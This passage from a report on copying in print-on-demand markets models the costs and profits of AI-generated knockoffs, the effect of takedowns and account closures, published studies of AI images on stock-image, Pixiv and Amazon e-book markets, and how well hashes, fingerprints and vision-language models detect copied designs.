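Five cents a day is a lot for a random design. Articore's creators earned A$54 million in a year from a catalogue of over 75 million designs, which is about a fifth of an Australian cent per design per day. The 4.9 million designs that sold averaged about three Australian cents a day. To earn five cents a day, a copier would have to pick designs that already sell well, as the shirt bots of 2019 did.

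The five days start when the copy goes up, not when the artist reports it. SunFrog usually took two to seven days to act on a complaint, so even if it acted in two, the artist would have had to find and report each copy within about three days.

The average life of a copy also depends on how many copies nobody finds. Suppose artists report some copies on the first day, the platform removes those at once, and the rest stay up for a year. At $5 a design, copying stops being profitable once artists catch 73% of copies, which cuts the average life to about 100 days. At $0.25 a design, they have to catch 98.6%. Faster handling of notices can't make up for copies that nobody reports, so once copies are cheap, the share that someone finds matters more than how fast the platform responds.

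### What a copied design costs in 2026

OpenAI bills image generation by the token, a small unit of output. Its current models cost $30 per million image tokens, so the 824-token sample image in its price calculator costs about 2.5 cents. The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* lists prices of 3.4, 6.7 and 13.4 cents per image for three Google models. *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google's October release halved the price per image for developers.

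Generated images were already cheap in 2025, when OpenAI opened its first GPT Image model to developers at roughly 2, 7 and 19 cents per image for low, medium and high quality. The large saving came from replacing twenty minutes of a person's work with a generator, and price cuts since then have saved a few cents per design.

Text costs even less to generate. At OpenAI's listed prices for its small model gpt-6-luna, a 150-word product description costs at most about a fiftieth of a cent.

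The seller still has to pay the marketplace. Under Etsy's *Fees & Payments Policy*, sellers pay 20 cents to list an item, whether or not it sells. The policy also provides for a one-time set-up fee but doesn't state the amount. *How much does it cost to start an Etsy shop*, a guide by the software vendor LitCommerce, puts the set-up fee at $15 to $29 for most new shops in September 2026. According to Shopify, it was $15 for some US sellers in February 2024.

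| Cost to the seller | Price in 2026 | Do generative tools lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing or redrawing a design | About 2.5 to 13.4 cents an image | Yes |
| Each variation on it | The same again | Yes |
| Mock-up of the product | Free on Redbubble, a few cents with a generator | Yes, unless the platform wants a real photograph |
| Product description | Under a tenth of a cent | Yes |
| Listing | Free on Redbubble, 20 cents on Etsy | No |
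| Opening an account | Free on Redbubble, usually $15 to $29 on Etsy | No |
| Finding buyers | 12% or 15% of orders that come through Etsy's outside advertising | No |
| Printing and shipping | A charge on each order | No |

One generated image and one Etsy listing together cost between 22 and 34 cents, so $0.25 is a realistic value of *c* there. Most of that is the 20-cent listing fee, which would remain even if images were free. On Redbubble, the image is the only cost, so a generated design that earns five cents a day pays for itself in between half a day and just under three days.

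These figures leave out the copier's time. Checking each image for two minutes at $15 an hour adds 50 cents, twice the combined cost of the image and listing fee, and raises the break-even life from five days to 15. A copier who generates ten versions and keeps one pays for all ten. The lowest figures therefore apply to someone who lists designs almost without looking at them.

Costs that arise only with a sale reduce *m* but don't change *c*. For example, Etsy's 15% advertising fee on a $25 order is $3.75. If every buyer came through those ads, a copier who would otherwise clear $5 would keep $1.25, and a 25-cent listing would take 20 days to recover its cost instead of five. Small shops can opt out of the ads, but then they have to attract buyers some other way, which an image generator can't do for them.

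### Cheaper knockoffs

Even before image generators, exact copies cost almost nothing to make because the copier needed only the artist's file. Generators mainly lower the cost of knockoffs, which used to require someone to redraw the picture. Knockoffs are also harder to find, since a search for the original image may miss them. For illustration, the table below is based on the assumption that a platform removes exact copies after ten days on average and knockoffs after 60.

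| Type of copy on Etsy | Cost | Earnings at 5 cents a day | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Knockoff redrawn by hand | $5.20 | $3.00 | –$2.20 |
| Knockoff from an image generator | $0.25 | $3.00 | $2.75 |

Copiers used to choose between a cheap copy that was easy to catch and a costly one that was hard to catch. With a generator, they can make a cheap copy that is hard to catch. In this example, the most profitable copy lasts 60 days instead of ten, even though the platform's enforcement got no worse.

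### What closing accounts adds

An account fee does little to deter a copier who can post unlimited listings. If an account costs $20 to open and the copier posts 1,000 listings, the fee adds two cents to the cost of each, and the time a listing must stay up to break even rises from 5 days to 5.4. If the platform caps a new account at ten listings, as Merch by Amazon has done, the fee adds $2 to each, and the break-even time rises to 45 days.

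Shop closures seem to matter little at the rate Etsy reported in 2019, when about one in seven sellers with a removed listing lost their shop during the year. Spread evenly over the year, that is a daily risk of about 0.04%, which shortens a copy's average life from 100 days to 96.

A strict three-strikes rule would do far more to deter copying, because an account with many copied listings attracts reports faster. Suppose an account has 100 copies that together earn $5 a day, and each has a 1% chance of being reported on a given day. The account gets about one report a day, so it earns about $5 between reports. With ten copies, it earns 50 cents a day and gets a report about every ten days, so it still earns about $5 between reports. The copier can therefore expect to earn about $15 before the third strike, however many designs the account holds. If a new account costs $20, copying loses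 money even if the designs are free.

In the formula, expected earnings per account are 3*m*/λ, which doesn't depend on *c*. Cheaper generation therefore weakens the deterrent effect of removing listings but not that of closing accounts, provided that accounts are expensive to replace and every report counts as a strike. Neither condition holds reliably. Redbubble accounts are free, and Etsy's figures suggest that it either counted batches of listings as one strike or allowed more than three strikes. A strict three-strike rule would also close honest shops after three mistaken notices.

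Platforms could also make copiers forfeit money, as SunFrog's user agreement allowed after a complaint. If a platform kept everything a listing had earned in the 30 days before removal, a 25-cent copy would have to last about 21 days on average to be profitable, instead of five. The platform would need to hold sellers' earnings for a month, which would hurt honest sellers who depend on that income.

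### When a notice isn't worth sending

The analysis so far assumes a fixed removal rate, but the rate depends on whether artists report copies. An artist gains from reporting a copy only if the sales she expects to lose to it are worth more than the time it takes to find and report it.

Suppose a single copy of the heron earns 50 cents a day, and half its buyers would otherwise have bought from the illustrator, who makes the same profit per sale. She loses 25 cents a day, or about $91 if the copy stays up for a year. Finding and reporting the copy takes 15 minutes. She values her time at $25 an hour, so the notice costs her $6.25 and is worth sending.

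If copiers split the same sales among 100 listings, each listing costs her about 91 cents a year. No single notice is worth sending, although she still loses $91 in total. With ten listings, each would cost her about $9, and she would still report them all. Cheap generation favors splitting because a copier pays little for 100 variations, and each one needs its own notice.

If a bulk reporting form that accepts many addresses cuts the work to two minutes a listing, a notice costs her 83 cents and is barely worth sending. Warwick Levy's roughly 1,000 listings would have taken 250 hours to report at 15 minutes each and about 33 hours at two minutes. The saving is smaller for knockoffs, since she still has to recognize each one by eye.

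Relisting lowers the value of a notice further. If the heron comes back under another account a week after removal, the notice protected only one week of sales. If the copy earns the copier 50 cents a day, that week is worth $1.75 to her, far less than the 15 minutes cost.

An artist deciding whether to report a copy also ignores the benefits to other people. If her report gives a seller a third strike, it protects every other artist that seller was copying, but only she spends the time. Each artist therefore has reason to report less than would be best for artists as a group. A trade association could correct for this by reporting on behalf of its members, and a platform could do so by searching for copies itself.

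As copying gets cheaper, a platform has to remove copies faster to deter it, and artists have less reason to report each one. The drop in reporting could matter as much as the need for faster removal, but its size is unknown because no platform publishes the share of copies that go unreported.

### Limited demand

The model treats *m* as fixed, which can't be right when copies multiply. A limited number of people want a shirt with a heron on it, and each extra copy divides them among more listings.

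Suppose the heron design earns $5 a day, split equally among the original and all its copies, and the platform removes 10% of the copies each day. A copy then lasts ten days on average, and new copies will keep appearing until each one earns just enough in that time to cover its cost.

| | Copy costs $5 | Copy costs $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each listing must earn | $0.50 a day | $0.025 a day |
| Copies on sale | 9 | 199 |
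| All copiers' takings | $4.50 a day | $4.98 a day |
| The artist's earnings | $0.50 a day | $0.025 a day |
| Copies to report | About 1 a day | About 20 a day |

Limited demand caps copiers' total revenue, and they end up making no profit. But there is no such limit on the number of copies, so the artist has about twenty times as many notices to send. Removing one of the 199 copies would hardly raise her sales, because most of its buyers would choose one of the other 198.

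Equal sharing is a pessimistic assumption for the artist, because some buyers follow her and buy from her shop, and search results put some listings well ahead of others. If shoppers look only at the first 50 results, copies below that earn nothing, and copiers have less reason to add more. Ranking established shops first would help honest artists in the same way, though it would hurt new ones.

An image generator can make a new picture for the same three cents as a knockoff, so a seller can avoid the risk of a takedown notice by not copying. Copying still offers information about what sells. Few of Articore's designs sell, so a copier who takes only proven ones could earn up to 15 times as much per listing as someone uploading new designs at random. Because drawing is now cheap, that information is a larger part of what a copier gains.

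Even honest sellers may end up with similar designs. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that better AI tools lead creators to rely on them more, which makes their work more alike. Two sellers who ask a generator for a heron in a raincoat might get nearly the same design without either having seen the other's. Each could report the other, and the platform would have little basis for deciding between them.

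Buyers could also make the picture themselves. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models a creator who charges each consumer a fixed fee, while consumers can use the same tools to make their own content. The creator spreads the cost of one work over many customers, while a consumer working alone pays all of it. When the tools are cheap enough, sharing that cost saves a consumer less than the fee, so consumers bypass the creator. They also bypass the creator when production is very expensive, because the fees can't cover the cost.

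Buyers save little by generating their own print-on-demand designs. On the $22 Redbubble shirt described earlier, the artist's markup is $2, so a buyer who generated a heron and ordered the shirt at the base price would save at most $2. Buyers who want a particular design they have seen have even less reason to generate one. Ali and colleagues also find that a creator who can charge more for better work may keep customers however cheap the tools become, and sellers on these sites set their own prices. Home-made designs could still take some sales from both the artist and the copier, most likely for simple slogans and gifts.

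### Copying that helps the originator

The law professors Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman argued in *The Piracy Paradox* (2006) that copying can help fashion designers. People buy fashionable clothes partly to stand out, they reasoned, so when cheap copies make a design common, its first buyers want something new and designers sell more new designs. They call this induced obsolescence. They also describe anchoring, in which copying helps the industry settle on a few trends each season, so shoppers know what is in fashion and buy it.

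The argument explains why an industry with little protection for the cut of a garment kept producing new designs. If it also applied to printed shirts, part of what is a loss in the model would be a gain, and an artist who got every copy removed might be worse off.

Induced obsolescence fits print-on-demand poorly. It works best when the original is expensive and the copy reaches different buyers, but a copied heron shirt often costs about the same as the original, appears in the same search results and may come from the same printer. Few people bought the original for status, so few will abandon it because others are wearing it.

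Designers also need time to sell before the copies arrive. An illustrator who spends eight hours on a drawing and values her time at $25 an hour needs $200 to break even. A Standard Redbubble artist keeps $1 per shirt at the default markup, so she would have to sell 200 shirts. A couture house may have months to earn back its costs, but in 2019 bots had copied shirts on sale within hours. If copies end her sales after ten shirts, she loses $190 on each design, and releasing new designs faster only adds to her losses.

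Anchoring, in which copies help establish a trend, helps an originator mainly when buyers can connect the trend with her. If a copy of her heron in a raincoat leaves out her name, it promotes the theme, which benefits the next seller as much as her. C. Scott Hemphill and Jeannie Suk, replying to Raustiala and Sprigman in 2009, distinguished following a trend from closely copying a particular design, and argued that the law could forbid close copies while leaving designers free to follow trends. Copyright already draws a similar line for pictures on shirts, which it protects more fully than the cut of a dress.

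Still, not every sale of a copy should be counted as a loss, and enforcement should not try to eliminate copying regardless of the consequences. Dai and colleagues describe the usual trade-off in intellectual property, in which exclusive rights keep others from free-riding on a creator's work but make it more expensive for everyone else to use and build on. Stricter removal has the same kind of drawback when it takes down parodies and lawful imitations.

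Whether a takedown is worth the artist's time also depends on what share of the copy's buyers would otherwise have bought the original. The earlier example assumed half. If the share is one in ten, a copy that earns five cents a day costs her under $2 a year, and she would do better to spend the 15 minutes drawing.

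## What happened in markets where AI images were allowed

The cost model suggests that cheap generation fills a market with similar pictures and shrinks each seller's share of sales. Economists have measured parts of this process on a stock-image site, an art-sharing site and Amazon's e-book store.

AI images can affect an art market in three ways that people arguing about AI and art tend to merge: more pictures go on sale, artists who don't use AI lose sales or attention (crowding out), and some of the new pictures copy particular works. These can happen separately. Suppose an illustrator sells a drawing of a heron in a yellow raincoat on Redbubble. If 500 generated herons appear there and halve her sales, they have crowded her out, but she has no grounds for a takedown notice if none of them looks like her drawing. If one seller uses AI to copy her drawing and sells two shirts, she does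 have grounds for a notice, even though she has hardly lost any sales.

Much besides AI changed in 2022 and 2023, so two of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares a group that AI affected with a similar group that it didn't, before and after AI arrived. If artists' sales fell by 30% in markets that admit AI images and by 10% in markets that ban them, the 10% would presumably reflect something that hit both, such as a weak economy, leaving about 20 percentage points attributable to AI. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, and if AI didn't affect the comparison group. For example, if artists moved to the markets that ban AI, uploads there would rise and the estimated damage elsewhere would be too large.

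### A stock-image site opens to AI

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large site where businesses and publishers pay a subscription to use stock images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and it began accepting them six months later. It did not allow AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns, so they could appear in searches for "tennis ball" but not "Starbucks". Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search terms as separate markets, 395 of them brands, and collected nearly 3.3 million images from about 62,000 producers.

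The table shows their estimates for the period after the site began allowing AI images. The later figures come from a revised abstract for a talk at Northwestern University, Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Change relative to markets that banned AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active producers | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | –20% | –15% |
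| Producers working without AI | –22% | –29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | –32% | –28% |

Some accounts give smaller increases for the 2025 version. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), an article for Stanford's business school, reports 78% more images and 39% more sales. Those numbers match the paper's regression coefficients, which are in logarithms and convert to increases of 119% and 48%.

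Output more than doubled in both versions, so there is little doubt that supply increased. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) also reports an increase at Adobe's stock library, where the photographer Robert Kneschke found that sellers had uploaded almost as many AI images in three years as other works in the previous 20. But upload counts don't show whether anyone bought the images.

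The sales figures are less certain, because the site shows whether an image has ever sold but not when. Goldberg and Lam assumed that each image sold in its first month. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the growth in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the drop in sales of images made without AI stayed at about a third. That drop is therefore better established than the growth of the whole market.

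Part of that loss began before buyers could choose labelled AI images. In the six months between the announcement and the opening, output of images made without AI was already 14% lower relative to the brand markets. Some artists probably left in protest or because they expected to lose out to AI. One asked on a contributors' forum, "how can we compete?" A fall in uploads can therefore reflect what artists expect AI to do as well as what it has done.

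Goldberg and Lam also worried that AI had affected their comparison group, so they repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand markets whose images looked least like those in each AI market. Buyers and artists would be less likely to switch between such markets. The estimated fall in images made without AI shrank from 20% to 13%, so 20% may be too high.

The results are mixed on whether illustrators are safer in niche markets. Output rose by about 163% in markets with fewer images than the median of 374, compared with 85% in larger ones. Sales of images made without AI fell less in the small markets (23%) than in the large ones (38%), but the share of new images made without AI that found a buyer fell more, by seven percentage points compared with four.

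### What "quality" and "variety" mean here

Goldberg and Lam report that quality rose, which they take as a sign that weaker artists left. They measured quality with a computer model that predicts, from an image's content, how likely it would have been to sell before AI arrived. The average score rose by less than half a point, from a base of 49.4. In the revised abstract, the gain is 10% for all images and 2% for those made without AI. Images score higher if they resemble pictures that used to sell, so a competent imitation of a popular picture would score well.

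Variety rose slightly too. For each market, the researchers converted images into lists of numbers that describe their content, averaged the lists for images made before AI, and measured how close new images came to that average. On a scale where 1 means identical, average closeness fell by 0.023, from about 0.66. Goldberg told Waikar that the AI images are "not just copies of one another or of existing images". A year later, the revised abstract described AI images as "heavily concentrated" among the possible kinds of picture and said that artists who don't use AI were moving into niches. The finding on variety is therefore less settled than those on supply and sales.

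Neither version of the variety result can show how much copying took place, because the researchers compared new images with a market's average, not with individual pictures. If most heron pictures were photographs of birds standing in water and one showed a heron in a raincoat, a regenerated copy of the raincoat picture would also be far from the average and count towards variety. The site also reviews every upload by hand and requires contributors to own what they submit, which probably kept many copies out of the data.

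### Lost attention on Pixiv

Artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, mostly show their work for free and earn money when viewers subscribe, commission work or buy printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines what happened there after Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that handled this style well, in October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations carried Pixiv's AI label, compared with 4% of comics. A generator that draws a character's clothes slightly differently each time can still make a good illustration, but a comic needs the character to look the same in every panel.

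Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists. Their data cover 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 and about 735,000 people who had posted before the generator came out. Fewer than one in 200 of those people switched to AI. Newcomers posted most of the AI pictures, and those who posted illustrations uploaded about 15 a month, ten times as many as the average established illustrator.

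Established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The most prolific 1% cut back by about 15%, while the least active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or finishing, which the label wouldn't always capture.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024), an earlier study, found a larger drop. It compared digital artists with craft artists on the art site DeviantArt and found that the digital artists published 21% fewer works after the site added an image generator. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to Lin's focus on prominent artists, who cut back most on Pixiv too. Unlike Pixiv, DeviantArt also put members' work into training data by default, so artists there might have stopped posting to protect their pictures, whether or not they were losing viewers.

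Kim and colleagues estimate that uploads by illustrators who usually linked to sites where they earned money fell 14.3% relative to those of comic artists who did the same. This doesn't show that professionals suffered most, because the commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to other comic artists'. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up slightly better than hobbyist illustrators', by about 6%.

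Kim and colleagues tested two explanations for the fall in uploads. One is that viewers' attention went elsewhere. Pixiv records when each viewer bookmarks a picture, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28% to 32% relative to comics. The two groups had already diverged two months before the launch, which the researchers attribute to an unusually large comics convention that August, but the later drop was larger and lasted. Bookmarks don't measure sales, but artists on Pixiv need attention before they can sell anything.

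The other explanation is direct competition from AI pictures on the same subject. Most Pixiv artists draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact, and AI users flocked to some franchises more than others. For each franchise, the researchers divided the monthly number of newcomers' AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. A ratio of 0.5 means one new AI picture for every two illustrations that used to appear. When the ratio was 0.1 higher, illustrations lost about 11% more bookmarks. The evidence that this competition made artists post less is much weaker, as uploads fell by only about 1.5% more and the result is statistically weak (p = 0.075).

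The illustrators most exposed to AI adapted by cutting back on the descriptive tags that AI users favored, a drop of two or three percentage points from about 20%, and by working across slightly more franchises.

Neither test examines whether one artist copied another's picture. Nearly three-quarters of the illustrations were fan art. A generated Pikachu and a hand-drawn one both use a character that belongs to Pokémon's owners, and the generated one may take nothing from the other artist's drawing. Pixiv restricts the collection of images, so Kim and colleagues had no pictures to compare.

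They also note that six months is a short time for artists and viewers to adjust, and that they couldn't see what artists earned on other sites. The comparison would be harder to repeat today because newer generators are better at keeping a character consistent, which leaves comic artists more exposed than they were in 2022.

NovelAI also affected Mihuashi, a Chinese site where clients commission artists directly and where prices, unlike those on the stock-image site, could change. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) reports that average prices there fell by 64% after the image model leaked. Print-on-demand sellers also set their own prices, so they could make fewer sales and earn less profit on each.

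### Self-published novels on Amazon

The most recent evidence concerns books, not designs. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so the researchers ran the full text of each through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it.

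| Text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text sold worse than average, but there were many of them, and by the second quarter of 2026 they made up about 20% of sales in the sample. A few sold very well, and the best-selling one brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut. The sample leaves out books that never reached a sales rank of 1.5 million, so AI's share of all uploads could be higher than its share of the sample.

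Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this flood of books diluted the market. Quarterly revenue rose to 8.9 times its starting level, but it was spread over 19.2 times as many selling books, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the sample has no books from before 2023. It starts almost empty and gains titles every quarter, while the older titles in it sell less and less. Average revenue would have fallen somewhat even without AI.

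Their comparison of launches is fairer. It measures each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, for 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the other group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached last and least. This pattern is roughly what crowding out would produce, but it rests on a single genre group, which might have been booming for other reasons. Unlike the studies of images, this one has no proper comparison group, and the researchers describe the results as associations.

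They also looked for reused language, which is closer to copying than what the other two studies measured. They calculated the share of each book made up of rare phrases, defined as runs of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Among the 50 top-earning books in each group, these phrases covered 45.0% of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in books with none. In the AI group, coverage rose by 7.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in revenue. In the other group it rose by 1.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two slopes was borderline significant (p = 0.063).

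More than a third of the text in best-selling novels with no detected AI also overlaps in this way, so overlap alone doesn't show plagiarism. One of the phrases found in AI books is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Thriller writers could easily come up with that independently, and no author would win a lawsuit over it. Prize-winning fiction had only 19.1% coverage, so the measure may mostly reflect how formulaic a book is. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that it captures overall overlap and can't establish that a book copied any specific title.

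### Why crowding out doesn't prove copying

| Study | More supply | Losses for people not using AI | Copying of particular works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Measured | Sales | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Measured | Bookmarks and uploads | Not measured |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, novels | Measured | Revenue per book, with no comparison group | Shared phrases only |

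All three studies found more supply and losses for people who didn't use AI, but none shows how often sellers copied a particular work. The amount of copying can't be inferred from the losses. If sellers who used to upload stolen files switched to generating new pictures, which cost no more than knockoffs, copying would fall while supply and artists' losses rose, and all three studies could still have found the same results. Similarly, an Etsy seller whose sales have halved can't tell from her own accounts whether she lost them to copies or to new pictures.

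Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, write that "competition without copying is not infringement". Lost sales can still matter in lawsuits against AI developers, who copied existing works to train their models. Judges deciding whether that copying was fair use consider its effect on the market for the originals, and in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) Judge Chhabria suggested that large numbers of competing AI works could count as harm to that market. But such a claim is against the company that trained the model, and it doesn't give an illustrator grounds to have a stranger's badger shirt removed from Redbubble.

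Even if platforms removed every copied design within an hour, artists would still face more competitors, and much of the damage described in these studies would remain. Limits on uploads or separate pages for AI work, both of which Kim and colleagues suggest, could bring back some of the lost attention without removing any copies.

### No study of print-on-demand listings

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of designs on a print-on-demand marketplace. The closest is *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), which studies products on the Chinese platform Alibaba that sellers advertise with AI-generated pictures and make only if customers order them. Eight fashion professionals who weren't told which pictures were AI-generated rated the AI designs close to human ones except in craft details. The AI items also attracted more clicks and purchases than other items in the same shops.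 This suggests that generated designs can sell, but a comparison within shops can't show whether competing designers lost sales or whether any of the designs were copies.

Researchers have collected Etsy listings for other purposes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) compares listings from different periods to see whether they have become more informative to AI shopping assistants. A study of copying could use a similar collection but examine the images instead of the text.

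Print-on-demand differs from the stock-image site in ways that probably make copying worse. The stock site has people check each image, pays every seller by the same formula, and can close the account of anyone who mislabels AI work. On Redbubble, an AI system approves uploads and a new account is free. The stock site's buyers also prefer pictures that nobody has used before, whereas someone buying a funny heron shirt may not care how many others exist. But a shirt still has to be printed and shipped, so cheaper pictures reduce a seller's total costs much less than on a site that sells only images.

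To separate the three effects, researchers would need a measure of each. They could count new designs each month in categories where generators help, such as illustrated shirts, and in categories where they don't, such as hand-thrown pots. They could track sales for shops that opened before 2022 and whose owners say they don't use AI. To measure copying, they would need a hand-checked random sample of designs, which doesn't yet exist for any print-on-demand site.

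## How well copies can be caught by automatic screening

Print-on-demand sites have too many designs to check by hand, but software can compare images quickly. Redbubble already has a tool that matches identical images, and SunFrog added software that reads text in pictures. Five kinds of screening differ mainly in what they compare.

| Method | What it compares | Exact copies | Counterfeits | Knockoffs |
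|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Every byte of the file | Only if the file is unchanged | No | No |
| Perceptual hash | The rough pattern of light and dark | Yes, unless cropped or tilted | No | Rarely |
| Learned fingerprint | Features that a neural network has learned to pick out | Most | No | Some |
| Logo and text recognition | Marks and words on a list | Only with a listed mark | Yes | Only with a listed mark |
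| Vision-language model | Whatever the question asks about | Yes | Famous marks | Some, with many false alarms |

Style imitation has no column because copyright generally allows it, so any flag on one is a mistake.

### Hashes and fingerprints

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes. Identical files give the same code, and changing one byte gives a completely different one. False matches are almost impossible, but resizing a picture, taking a screenshot of it or uploading it to a site that compresses it changes the bytes. Someone who saves the preview picture of the heron shirt never has the illustrator's original file, so a file hash would miss the copy. File hashes are mainly useful against a seller who uploads the same file again from a new account.

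A perceptual hash is a code that represents how an image looks. PDQ, which Meta developed, shrinks an image to a 64-by-64 grid of greys and summarizes the broad pattern in 256 bits. Compressing the image changes only a few bits, so software treats two codes that differ slightly as a match.

A learned fingerprint is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image. Developers can train the network to give edited versions of the same picture similar lists, and software then compares images by measuring the distance between their lists. SSCD is one well-known example.

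In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 21 of these methods on product photographs from Amazon listings. They registered 5,000 photographs and mixed them with about 94,000 others. They then made altered versions of 2,000 of the registered photographs, for example by cropping or compressing them, and checked whether each method found the right original. They set the thresholds so that two unrelated pictures would falsely match about once in ten million comparisons.

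The best learned fingerprint found 75.5% of the altered images, and PDQ found 49.5%. Nearly every method worked well after compression, resizing and changes in brightness, but the methods differed widely on cropped images. With only the middle 70% of each side kept, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while SSCD did so 98% of the time. PDQ also never ranked the right original first when the picture was tilted by 15 degrees.

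Recoloring matters a lot for shirts, which sellers often offer in several colors. The benchmark included 216 recolored or remounted versions of registered photographs. SSCD matched 139 of them, PDQ 31, and an older perceptual hash only three. Kazempourradi and colleagues reported these versions separately from other photographs of the same products. A platform looking for copies would want to catch the altered versions.

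Every method did badly when the picture was only part of a larger one. The best method found 58% of pictures pasted onto another photograph and 18% of those pasted into a screenshot, and the hashes found none. An outside service that searches shops for the heron faces this problem, because shops show the design on a photograph of a shirt. The platform can make the easier comparison because it has the flat file that the seller uploaded.

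The leading fingerprinting methods were trained on data that only non-commercial projects may use. The best method without that restriction found 65.0% of copies. A large platform could train its own, but a small one would probably have to accept that lower rate or buy a service.

Simple designs cause false matches. *MONET* (2026), a paper on building a large image dataset, found that SSCD caught crops, overlays and color changes that a perceptual hash had missed, but also matched unrelated quotes and bar charts that shared a template. Two mugs with different jokes in the same typeface could easily cause the same error. An earlier study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), found high SSCD scores that came only from an image's simple texture.

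### Logos and words

Logo recognition searches a picture for known marks, and text recognition reads any words in it so that software can check them against a list. These methods can catch a counterfeit even if the rest of the picture is new. They can't catch a copied drawing of a heron that contains no name or logo.

*WeMM-Ecom* (2026), which covers AI models for shopping on the Chinese app WeChat, tests whether they can find brand logos and identify a product's brand. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared general-purpose models on shopping tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had the best averages, but Llama 4 Scout was best at recognizing brands. The models also tended to overrate how similar two products were, because they compared the titles and overlooked small differences in the pictures. This is a serious weakness for finding copied designs, since a seller can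 give a stolen drawing any title.

### Judging redrawn designs

Image generators make knockoffs by redrawing a picture, which none of these alterations involved. To detect these knockoffs, researchers have tried vision-language models, AI models that take both images and text. A platform can give such a model the original and the suspected copy and ask whether they are too similar.

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a more elaborate version that uses GPT-4o. The model describes each picture's composition, colors and theme, then discards elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as common motifs. Three copies of the model score how similar the remaining elements are and debate the scores for up to five rounds, and another copy gives the final score.

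The tests used three sets of images. One had 4,000 pairs of real and AI-generated pictures, which people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a copy. The other two had 60 generated images each, based on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks, with half infringing. The table gives the share that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Pairs scored by people | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
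|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 44% | 58% | 90% |
| PDF-Embedding, a fingerprint trained on similar pairs to the first set | 80% | 62% | 82% |
| CopyJudge | 76% | 92% | 93% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. Only about 27% of those pairs were copies, judging by the methods that flagged nearly everything, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 73%. Working back from the published scores, CopyJudge caught a little under half of the copies, and a little over half of its flags were right. SSCD caught more than 80% of the copies, but only about 30% of its flags were right.

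The other two columns suggest why some knockoffs are harder to catch than others. A generated version of a famous painting usually keeps its composition, so a fingerprint can match it. A cartoon character can appear in any pose, and SSCD did little better than chance on those images. A copy that keeps the heron at its bus stop resembles the paintings, while one that puts the same heron in the same raincoat on a bicycle resembles the cartoons. Each set has only 60 images, and the gap between CopyJudge and SSCD on artworks is two images.

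*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested models on harder lookalikes. It used 200 images, some infringing and some merely similar, for each of five characters, including Batman and Super Mario. Without being shown examples, Claude 3.5 caught every infringing image, but only 42% to 64% of its flags were right, depending on the character. For GPT-4o, that share ranged from 37% to 71%. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) notes that newer models are much better at understanding images, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

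*EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether someone made a suspect image by running a particular original through an AI editor. A captioning model describes both images, and the system uses the descriptions to re-edit both with each of five editing programs. If one of those programs made the suspect image from the original, its new versions should closely resemble the suspect. A classifier then makes the decision using six measures of similarity.

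The system caught 97.8% of 500 edited images, half of them based on paintings and other artworks. It wrongly flagged 1% of 400 pairs in which neither picture came from the other, although many of those pairs were alike, such as two frames from one video. When the researchers asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, about each pair, it caught about 10% of the edits. It missed most of the edits, whereas the models in the character test flagged too much.

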